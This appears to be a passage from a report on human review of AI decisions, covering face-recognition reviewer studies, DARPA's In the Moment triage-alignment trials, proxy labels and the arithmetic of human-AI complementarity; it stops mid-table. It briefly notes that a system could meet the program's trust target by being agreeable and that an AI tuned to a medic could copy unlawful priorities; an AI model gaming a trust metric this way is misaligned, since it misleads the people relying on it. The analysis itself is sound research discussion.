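The best case for human review comes from a study whose reviewers never saw the system's verdict. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) ran two openly available systems on 5,460 pairs of faces. At least one system was wrong on 363 pairs, including 126 false matches. The researchers showed those 363 pairs, along with 180 that both systems had got right, to people recruited online. Three people judged each pair, and their answers were averaged.

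The groups of three repeated only 6 of the 126 false matches, or 4.8 per cent, and made none on the 90 different-person pairs that the systems had got right. But they judged about 30 per cent of the same-person pairs to show different people. Police reviewers who made errors at these rates would lose some good leads but would seldom put the wrong person under suspicion.

Reviewers probably did better here than on candidate lists because of how the wrong faces were chosen. The 5,460 pairs came from only 600 people, and some of the false matches paired people whose gender or ethnic appearance visibly differed. Reviewers were less sure when the two faces were alike in those respects. A police search goes through a large gallery and puts the closest lookalikes at the top of the list, so a reviewer there sees mostly difficult false matches. The 4.8 per cent figure also comes from averaging the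 judgments of three people who had not seen a verdict, and a lone officer looking at a ranked list has neither advantage.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also rescaled the similarity scores to run from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and found that the systems' errors tended to lie near the middle. They then simulated a workflow that sent people the pairs nearest the threshold first, with priority for pairs on which the two systems disagreed. Reviewing 10 per cent of the pairs in this order corrected 148 errors, compared with 27 without this ordering, and raised accuracy by about three percentage points from 93.5 per cent. Kokje and colleagues had little success when they showed the score to reviewers, so it may be more useful for choosing which cases people review.

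Independence also matters when there are two reviewers, as EU law requires for some uses of face recognition. If each accepts 30 per cent of false matches and they judge independently, both will accept 9 per cent. The figure will be higher if both have seen the same verdict and it has made them more willing to accept a match. Hua and colleagues point to earlier research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgments did better than either alone, a result that people working directly with a system have rarely matched.

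### Who does the reviewing

Job experience does not guarantee skill at matching faces. In studies that Mueller and colleagues review, passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people, although one German study found an advantage for passport officers. Trained forensic examiners do better, and so do "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to tell faces apart. Individual passport officers also vary widely, scoring from 57 to 95 per cent in a 2014 test by White and colleagues.

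A reviewer's skill may also depend on the race of the people in the images. In the comparison of human and machine errors, white participants were wrong on 10 per cent of pairs of white faces and 45 per cent of pairs of Black faces. Black participants were wrong on 4 per cent of pairs of Black faces and 55 per cent of pairs of white faces. Asian participants showed no such advantage with Asian faces. At least one system had already misjudged most of these pairs, so the error rates are not typical, but they suggest that one officer could find the same candidate list harder than another would.

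In the largest recent study of face recognition skill, *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People who were better at recognising faces agreed with the systems at least 15 per cent more often, depending on the system, according to Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi therefore advises organisations to measure how good their reviewers are, just as they measure a model.

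Choosing reviewers by testing their skill at matching faces is sensible and fairly easy, because the correct answers are known. But the study measured agreement about similarity, and a reviewer acting as a safeguard has to disagree with the software when it is wrong. A skilled reviewer who sees faces much as the software does will be right more often than an average one, but might also be misled by the same lookalike. Finding out would take an experiment in which people of known skill review a system's actual false matches.

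### A wrongful arrest

In January 2020, Robert Julian-Borchak Williams became the first person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face recognition match. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, citing the New York Times for his case, add that many more have since come to light, often with signs of racial bias.

An arrest like this takes two failures. First, the software returns the wrong person, a false match that a tester with the two images could reproduce. Then officers act on the match without confirming that he is the person in the picture. This second failure depends on what the officers saw, what they believed about the software and what else they checked, none of which a false match rate measures.

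Checking a match is also harder than it sounds. Suppose investigators show the suspect's photograph to a witness, who says that it looks like the thief. This does little to confirm the match, because the software picked that photograph out of the gallery for its resemblance to the thief, and an innocent lookalike would pass the same check. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as where the suspect was at the time of the theft, is a much better test.

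Defendants have begun to ask how these systems work. In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey case described by the Lucy Family Institute, a court required a police department to disclose the design of its software so that the defendant could challenge the evidence. The design would help an expert judge how likely a false match was. To challenge the second failure, the defence would also need to know who else was on the candidate list, whether the reviewer saw a score and what investigators did next.

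### Why the team is harder to test than the tool

Researchers who study reviewers still know the correct answers, but their results depend on how hard the faces are to match, how often the system is wrong, how skilled the reviewer is and whether the reviewer sees the system's verdict before or after giving an answer. NIST can reuse its stored photographs, but a police force that changes its software, screen layout or staff would need new trials with people.

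Those trials require many judgments, and the number grows as the software improves and its errors become rarer. Suppose a system is wrong on one pair in 1,000. To see how reviewers handle 100 of its errors, a researcher would need 100,000 judgments. At about six seconds each, roughly the usual pace without time pressure, that is 167 hours of work. The researcher could divide the work among 100 people, but each would see only one error on average, too few to show who is good at catching them.

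Researchers usually add errors to the system's verdicts so that participants have some to catch. Hua and colleagues modelled theirs on a system that had made no mistakes on their pairs, so they reversed six of its verdicts. Mueller and colleagues chose not to add any, which made their experiment more realistic but left no system errors to catch. Adding errors has a drawback too, because people rely less on a system that they see failing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues argue in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* that organisations propose human oversight of face recognition far more often than anyone tests whether it works. Later studies have begun to test this, but mostly with members of the public, who lose nothing by wrongly declaring a match.

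The experiments support a narrower version of the thesis. Problems of reliance begin when an investigator acts on the match, even though the software has not changed, so the difficulty comes from how the tool is used as well as from the technology.

Unlike face matching, an arrest also requires investigators to weigh the harm of detaining an innocent person against the harm of leaving an offender free. The physician faces a similar choice when deciding whether to treat an uncertain condition.

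## Defining a good decision when experts disagree

Testers can't score a decision until they define what a good one would have been. For a face match, they can check records of who is in each photograph. For an arrest or a triage decision, they may have no correct answer to check against, because nobody knows the outcome, the records contain only a proxy for it, or competent people want different things.

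### Unknown outcomes, proxy labels and rival goals

Some outcomes are unknown only for a while. A doctor who sends a patient home will often learn within weeks whether the patient got worse. Other outcomes stay unknown because they would have followed from the option that wasn't chosen. In both cases, testers at least know what they would like to observe.

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, US health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted how much a patient's care would cost instead of how much care the patient needed. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the software gave the same score.

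Suppose two patients are equally ill. One lives near a clinic, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $6,000. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost, and predicts both costs exactly, will put the patient near the clinic first and still score perfectly on a test of prediction accuracy. The mistake appears only when someone compares the software's scores with a separate measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

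Better records would not resolve disagreements between competent people who weigh goals differently. A medic might have time to treat either one badly wounded soldier or two less badly wounded ones. Treatment would raise the badly wounded soldier's chance of survival from 10 to 50 per cent, and that of each of the others from 70 to 95 per cent. Treating the pair gives 2.0 expected survivors (0.10 + 0.95 + 0.95), and treating the single soldier gives 1.9 (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.70). A medic who wants the most survivors will treat the pair, and one who wants to help whoever is in the greatest danger will treat the single soldier, even though they agree on every probability.

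### Scoring by majority

Testers without ground truth often ask several experts and use the majority view as the answer key. Suppose 100 medics consider the case above and 60 would treat the pair first. Scoring by majority marks the other 40 wrong. If the split reflects settled priorities, the same 40 will be marked wrong in every similar case, however skilled they are. Software that always treats the pair first will score 100 per cent, while the medics average 60 per cent. Its developer could then claim that it beats human experts, even though it only makes the same choice as the larger group.

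Comparing the software with a randomly chosen medic also favours the majority choice. Software that always treats the pair will agree with the medic 60 per cent of the time. Software that matches the experts' split, treating the pair in 60 per cent of cases and the single soldier in 40 per cent, will agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

However, some of the 40 medics may have misjudged the injuries, and a tester who attributes every disagreement to values would excuse their mistakes. The tester can check for this by giving all the medics the same survival estimates and asking them again. Those who change their answer probably disagreed about the facts, and those who don't probably have different priorities.

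### How In the Moment replaces the answer key

DARPA announced its In the Moment program in March 2022 to build and evaluate AI for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. The idea came from medical imaging, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare the software's boundary with the range of boundaries experts draw. If the software's boundary falls within that range over many trials, they call the software comparable to a human. The analogy with triage is loose, because an organ has a real edge and a line between two experts' lines may be a sensible compromise, while there is no midpoint between treating one casualty first and treating the other first.

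DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation. The developers therefore do not evaluate their own algorithms, although DARPA pays for all of the work.

The method starts by measuring a person's *decision attributes*, which are tendencies that affect many of their choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios that test six attributes, including risk aversion. A risk-averse medic might choose a plan certain to save four of ten casualties over one equally likely to save nine or none, even though the gamble saves 4.5 on average.

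Later experiments used other attributes. The table lists some from *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) and *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

| Attribute | What it measures | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of life | Priority given to saving the most people | Cohn and colleagues |
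| Quality of life | Preference for patients likely to function well afterwards | Cohn and colleagues |
| Merit focus | Weight given to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened | McVay and colleagues |
| Affiliation focus | Preference for patients connected with one's own unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | Priority given to protecting oneself in danger | McVay and colleagues |
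| Search or stay | Readiness to look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones | McVay and colleagues |

To measure these tendencies, researchers present short scenarios that force a trade-off. In one of Cohn's scenarios, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 such questions per person in each scenario, but they asked fewer and used statistical methods to compensate.

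**Building a distribution.** Each answer receives a score for the attribute. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hump at each score and adds the humps into a curve, which shows how consistently the person leans one way. When Cohn and colleagues used a single number per person instead, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions they had designed to match perfectly.

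DARPA originally planned to build a distribution from the responses of many trusted experts, but each of these curves describes one person. A system may therefore fall within the experts' range without resembling the medic who will use it, or match that medic but differ from most other experts.

**Tuning the algorithm.** Hu and colleagues tuned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with written instructions that define an attribute and describe how people who score high or low on it behave. In the most elaborate version, they collected five answers under "high" instructions and five under "low" ones. If the target was high, they counted each "low" answer as a vote against that option. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design, in which the model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option closest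 to the person's target.

In an example from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the more serious injuries. The untuned model therefore treats the thief first. After the researchers tune it to reward moral merit, it treats the other person first.

In their tests, tuning by instruction raised the share of answers that fitted the target from about 50 per cent to between 66 and 75 per cent, depending on the language model. The share starts near 50 per cent because an untuned model gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, so it usually fits one target and misses the other. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The scenario writers labelled each option as high or low on an attribute, which gives the tests an answer key, but the key shows only which choice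 a priority implies, not whether a medic should have that priority.

**Scoring the match.** Cohn and colleagues compared the person's distribution, *P*, with the system's, *Q*, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *M* be the average of the two distributions and *H* the entropy of a distribution, which measures how spread out it is. Then:

divergence = *H*(*M*) − ½ × [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)]

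Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a medic favours the larger group in 80 per cent of trade-offs, a system that does so in 70 per cent has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic's choices, and one that does so in 20 per cent has a divergence of about 0.28.

A system can match the distribution of a medic's decisions without matching the individual decisions. If the medic favours the larger group in five cases out of ten and the system favours it in the other five, the divergence between their distributions is zero even though they disagree on every case.

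DARPA planned to collect decisions on the same scenarios from a tuned algorithm, an untuned one and a human triage professional. Other professionals would then see the decisions, without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

### Results of the trials

In the first structured experiment, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. Contrary to expectation, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute, volume of life or quality of life. The researchers thought that about 12 questions per attribute had been too few, and that participants had lacked the information to apply their priorities with confidence.

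They then simplified the scenarios, added an estimate of how badly each casualty was hurt, and changed how they built the distributions. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not reliably for quality of life. It predicted them for quality of life only after they re-scored the same data using reference answers from a larger group of people. These changes were reasonable, but when researchers adjust a method until it works, they need to confirm it on new data.

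McVay and colleagues, the program's evaluation team, report a clearer result from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes and then showed them decisions by AI systems, including one tuned to resemble the participant, one tuned to differ and an untuned baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems were tuned to one attribute and 0.23 when they were tuned to several, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

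Both results can be true, because someone who trusts one system only slightly more may still choose it every time. The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers picked the closest and most distant matches for each participant. McVay and colleagues also report that attribute scores predicted how participants behaved in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This is some evidence that the questions also measure how people act.

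These figures come from presentation slides. An article on the same question, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, and its title gives the same conclusion.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of a simpler kind of alignment. The 263 participants were civilians without medical training, recruited mostly through Reddit. They made triage choices and then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. When it made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (*p* = 0.02). For example, if 50 per cent of participants would give a rating above a certain level after seeing the opposite choice, about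 65 per cent would do so after seeing the same choice.

This effect may come partly from the measure itself, because the survey included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the participant and the AI agreed, but their tests of that interaction were far from significant (*p* = 0.36 and 0.89).

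British and American researchers ran further trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, describes the design. Participants worked through scenarios on a desktop and then in virtual reality so that researchers could measure attributes including merit and affiliation focus. They then reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities matched or opposed their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The article gives no results, and UK Defence Journal reported that analysis was still under way.

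### Similarity, trust and quality

Willingness to delegate is itself a proxy label for whether a system's decisions deserve trust, and it can rise without the decisions getting any better. In the civilian pilot, "aligned" meant only that the AI had made the same choices as the participant, so the result may only show that people trust those who agree with them. People also favour an AI's moral verdicts when these match their own beliefs, according to *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*.

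That paper adds that such a preference is not always a bias. A medic who wants to save as many people as possible has good reason to choose a stand-in who wants the same. But she can infer little from their shared priorities about whether the stand-in can spot internal bleeding. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians who trusted AI were more likely to accept its recommendations, but that clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations were correct.

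Trials that use only scenarios with no right answer cannot show whether alignment makes people overlook bad medicine. A more informative trial would have the aligned system make some clear medical errors, such as missing a haemorrhage, and offer medics a competent system with different priorities as the alternative. If medics still preferred the aligned system, their willingness to delegate would be a poor guide to quality.

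A system matched to one medic may also copy that medic's faults. A medic who regularly passes over the badly wounded may be trying to save the most people, or may underestimate how many of the badly wounded would survive with treatment. Both reasons can lead to the same choices and therefore the same profile, so a system tuned to that profile could turn a factual mistake into a fixed priority. Cohn and colleagues reduced this risk by adding severity estimates to their scenarios, so that every participant starts from the same information.

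Some priorities are wrong in themselves. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who puts members of her own unit first for any other reason breaks that rule, and so would an AI tuned to match her. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between medics are acceptable before developers reproduce them. In the Moment includes a team that advises on legal, moral and ethical questions.

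The program's best argument is that an untuned system is not neutral either. When the untuned model treated the thief first, it put severity ahead of merit. Many medics would approve, but nobody using the model had chosen that priority. Matt Turek, then the program's manager, argued in DARPA's announcement that fixed risk values would not suit combat, where situations and commanders' intentions change. *From Talk to Triage* argues more broadly for identifying the values that matter in each setting and evaluating both an AI's values and its actions. Measuring a medic's priorities at least lets others see them and object.

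DARPA wants people to be willing to trust the AI and to have good reason to, and *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. But according to Kitware, the performance goal for the program's second phase, which began in April 2025, is to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 per cent. A developer could reach that figure by making a system agreeable, so it would mean more alongside a separate test of the parts of triage that have right answers, such as recognising injuries and predicting survival.

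### When imperfect alignment is enough

People regularly delegate to others who do not fully share their values. An investor may use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it makes sense to delegate to an AI in the same way. It considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

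Delegating every possible decision would require an extreme degree of trust. Even if the AI shares the person's values, the person must meet a condition called total trust. For any quantity *X* and any level *t*:

the person's expectation of *X*, after learning that the AI expects *X* to be at least *t*, must also be at least *t*

If a medic learns that the AI expects at least five survivors, for example, she must expect at least five too, and the same must hold for every other quantity. If the AI may have different values, she must also be sure that once she learned its beliefs and values, she would prefer the same action it does. Hardly anyone could meet these conditions with a colleague, let alone with a machine.

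Delegating a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 points on average, so she would open it if she decided alone. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob knows one of the two values that the box does not contain. But he is also biased, and is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 points more than Alice does or 3 points less.

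If Bob had no bias, his choices would earn Alice 2.33 points on average, so his information is worth 0.33 points to her. With the bias, they earn her 1.92. The bias lowers her average by 0.42 points, which is more than the information is worth, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their total for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices and exaggerates the gap.

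A smaller bias would do no harm. If Bob valued opening the box at half a point more or less than Alice does, he would still make the same choices as an unbiased Bob, and she should delegate to him.

For triage, this means that some difference in priorities between an AI and a medic may be worth accepting if the AI estimates survival better. Reach could matter even more, because a system that sorts dozens of casualties at once might save people the medic would never have got to. But greater reach can also make things worse by giving the system access to more harmful options. Participants in the trials judged decisions on the same small set of scenarios, so their answers provide little evidence about the value of reach.

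The calculation assumes that the person and the AI consistently maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true in practice, especially for AI systems based on neural networks. It also requires an estimate of which decisions will arise. It uses one person's values as the standard, but in triage the medic, the commander and the casualties may all have a claim to set the priorities.

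Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn from repeated experience whether to delegate, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Alice can open many boxes and count her points, whereas a medic would have to learn from real casualties and would still need to decide how many points each outcome was worth.

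## When a person and an AI decide better together than apart

A person who gets advice from an AI still has to choose between their own judgment and the AI's. When the pair does better than either alone, this is called complementarity. It requires that each is right in some cases where the other is wrong, and that the person recognises often enough which of them is right.

### How accurate the pair can be

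Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 patients have a fracture, and later scans settle every case.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

The doctor alone gets 70 cases right and the AI alone gets 80. When they agree, the doctor has nothing to choose between, so her choices matter only in the 30 cases where they disagree. Let the *follow rate* be how often she adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and the *keep rate* how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right. Then:

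team accuracy = both right + (AI only right × follow rate) + (person only right × keep rate)

| What the doctor does | Follow rate | Keep rate | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always takes the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Chooses fairly well | 75% | 60% | 81 |
| Chooses less well | 60% | 50% | 77 |
| Chooses perfectly | 100% | 100% | 90 |

Perfect choice gives 90 and not 100 because neither of them had the right answer in the last 10 cases. To beat the AI, the doctor has to correct more of its errors than she introduces:

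person only right × keep rate > AI only right × (1 − follow rate)

With rates of 75 and 60 per cent, she corrects 6 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules it in 5 cases, so she gets 81 right. With rates of 60 and 50 per cent, she corrects 5 errors and wrongly overrules it in 8 cases, so she gets 77 right. That is still better than the 70 she gets right without advice, but the hospital would have done better to use the AI's answers, 80 of which were right.

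Willingness to take advice is not enough. If the doctor follows the AI in 75 per cent of disagreements, whether or not it is right, her keep rate is only 25 per cent and she gets 77.5 cases right on average. A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad will always average between 70 and 80.

A more accurate AI makes complementarity harder to achieve. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the doctor is right in 70, including 2 of the 5 that the AI gets wrong. That leaves 27 cases in which only the AI is right. Even if the doctor keeps all her correct answers, she has to follow the AI in at least 26 of those 27 to beat its accuracy.

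The same arithmetic explains why the participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment were less accurate than the system. They passed up about half of their chances to adopt its correct answers, which left them wrong on more than 13 per cent of all pairs. The system was wrong on only 7.7 per cent, so the participants would have been less accurate even if they had corrected all of its errors.

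### Measuring reliance

Researchers call the follow rate "relative AI reliance" and the keep rate "relative self-reliance". *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines each as a fraction of the cases in which only the person or only the AI was right. Experimenters can calculate these rates only if they record what people thought before seeing the advice. Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that experimenters cannot infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

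How often people follow an AI's recommendations reveals very little about whether they follow the right ones. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every case right if they override it exactly when it is wrong, but only a third of cases right if they override it only when it is right. So if a vendor reports that doctors accepted 67 per cent of an AI's recommendations, that is almost no evidence of whether they were right to accept them.

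In some settings, people can choose well between their own answer and an AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of the chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own 1.7 per cent of the time. The doctor in the example would get 89 cases right at those rates. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5 per cent. Skill at answering the questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams took too little advice, and some weak ones took too much.

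### When both make the same mistakes

The most that a choice between two answers can achieve is 100 per cent minus the share of cases that both get wrong. That share depends on how strongly their errors go together. Let *p* and *a* be the error rates of the person and the AI, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then:

both wrong = *p* × *a* + *r* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × *a*(1 − *a*)]

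In the fracture example, the doctor is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the AI in 20 per cent and both in 10 per cent, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.22. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 6 per cent of cases, and a doctor who always chose correctly between the two answers would be right in 94 per cent. If the correlation were about 0.76, the doctor would be wrong in every case that the AI got wrong. However well she chose, the final decision would then be right in at most 80 per cent of cases, the same as the AI alone.

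In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to determine exactly how correlated a person's and an AI's errors can be before combining their answers stops helping. They consider rules that combine the two answers using only each party's confidence, such as taking the more confident answer. Such a rule works if whoever is right tends to be more confident. In their model, as errors become more correlated, a larger share of the remaining disagreements are cases in which both are unsure, and confidence is a poor guide to who is right. They conclude that above a certain correlation, no rule of this kind can beat the better party.

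Guo and colleagues' general idea is plausible, but their exact threshold is doubtful. For two judges who are each right with probability *q*, their formula reduces to *q*² / (1 − *q*). At 50 per cent accuracy this gives a threshold of 0.5. At 80 per cent it gives 3.2, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's explanation gives a threshold of 0.8 for the same accuracy. Guo and colleagues do state that the formula is exact only for judges who are barely better than guessing, but few people would want advice from such judges.

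They also tested the threshold on existing data from people and AI models that had classified the same images. Statistically combining their answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in pairings below the threshold and a negligible 0.3 points in the rest. The paper reports 4,000 pairings from 145 people and 20 models, although pairing every person with every model gives only 2,900. The accuracy results support the claim that shared errors reduce the gain from combining answers, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular hospital should use a particular AI.

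### Counting the same evidence twice

The person and the AI often make errors on the same cases because they have seen the same evidence. A doctor may then treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose she puts the chance of a disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, before any tests. A blood test result multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The AI has seen the same blood test and nothing else, and also reports 50 per cent. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she arrives at 80 per cent, a worse estimate than she had before the AI's accurate report.

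Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from combining the two badly. What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the person already has:

- **Little overlap:** Even people who neglect the correlation benefit from advice. The pair does best at first, and a sufficiently good AI eventually does better alone.
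- **Moderate overlap:** A weak AI makes people worse, so it is better to withhold its advice. A stronger one helps, and a still stronger one does better alone.
- **High overlap:** Advice is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But people could get better at using it. For example, a doctor who knew that the AI had read the same blood test could avoid counting the result twice. The model also doesn't address whether anyone would accept an AI deciding alone.

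Combining a person's evidence with an AI's can sometimes lead to a better decision than always choosing the better of their two answers. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which the doctor and the AI have different evidence. Suppose that one patient in 100 has the disease, that each party's evidence multiplies the odds by ten, and that treatment is worthwhile above 20 per cent. Each alone would put the probability at about 9 per cent and advise against treatment. Together, their evidence raises it to about 50 per cent. If the patient has the disease, both answers were wrong, so choosing between them could not have helped. A doctor who sees the AI's probability and evidence can therefore make a better decision than one who sees only "no treatment".

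### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The doctor in these examples can work out how reliable the AI is, but in a new use she may have no record of how its predictions turned out. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be sure that using the AI will help. They compare the pair only with the person alone, not with the AI alone, so their standard is lower than the usual standard for complementarity.

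With full knowledge of the AI's track record, almost any new information helps, because the person can give it exactly the weight it deserves. Without that record, the person needs a guarantee that holds for every plausible level of AI quality. Byun and Wilder show that one exists for forecasts of a quantity when:

largest plausible shared error < smallest plausible link between AI and truth × share of noise in the person's own forecasts

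"Shared error" and "link" are covariances, which measure how far two quantities move together. If noise accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in a person's forecasts and the link is at least 0.5, the shared error has to be below 0.15 for the AI to be certain to help. For a better forecaster with only 10 per cent noise, the limit falls to 0.05, so skilled people have the most trouble finding such an AI. If the errors are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI is known to have at least some link with the truth, a guaranteed improvement is available.

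Byun and Wilder compared the errors in human forecasts with those in forecasts by GPT-5, a language model from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 on 43 social-science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how far people and language models think alike. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that answer in different ways. The human forecasts in this data set were also strangely poor, with a squared error about twice what answering 50 per cent every time would produce.

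Byun and Wilder then told the AI to argue against the obvious answer, to correct likely human errors, or to use different information. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only telling the AI to argue against the obvious answer in the survey experiments turned the correlation negative. This reduced the error of the combined forecast by about 6 per cent compared with the best use of human forecasts alone. They suggest training models to supply what people lack, since changing the instructions is rarely enough.

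### The most accurate AI may not be the best partner

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made a related point about training. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case unaided, which takes effort. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *b* points, and solving a case costs *e* points. If the person is right with probability *q* when working alone, accepting is worthwhile when the AI's confidence is at least:

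*q* − *e* / (1 + *b*)

If the person is always right, *e* is half a point and *b* is 1 point, the minimum confidence is 75 per cent. The invented example below compares two models on 100 cases.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where it is confident, all of them correct | 40 | 60 |
| Cases where it is unsure | 60 (42 correct) | 40 (20 correct) |
| Accuracy alone | 82% | 80% |
| Team's points | 70 | 80 |

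Model X is more accurate, but its extra correct answers come in cases where it is only 70 per cent reliable, and the person rightly solves those from scratch. With Model Y, the person has 20 fewer cases to solve, and the model's poor performance on the rest does no harm because nobody uses those answers.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected points instead of accuracy. This worked on artificial data built to resemble their example. A simple model's accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.3 per cent, but the points the team earned rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per case. On four real data sets covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, expected points usually rose but points earned fell for both kinds of model they tried. This happened because expected points rise when a model is more confident in correct answers, whereas points earned depend only on whether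 the decision is right. So the principle holds, but this way of training for it mostly failed. The calculation also assumes that people trust the AI's stated confidence exactly as much as they should.

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, extend the idea to an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice. For example, if people never use a flight-booking assistant for business trips because it doesn't know their employers' rules, its designer can make it worse at booking business trips to make it better at booking holidays. They prove that the best delegate can outperform the most accurate standalone system by an arbitrarily large margin. Finding that delegate is computationally hard in general. Repeatedly retraining the system on the cases that people hand over often works quite well, although it can settle on a design that is better than similar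 ones but not the best overall.

Which of two advisers is better depends on who will use it and which cases they will want help with, so a buyer cannot choose between them by comparing their test scores. The operator of an automatic gate more or less can choose between two face matchers that way.

### What experiments found up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the evidence. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

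| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
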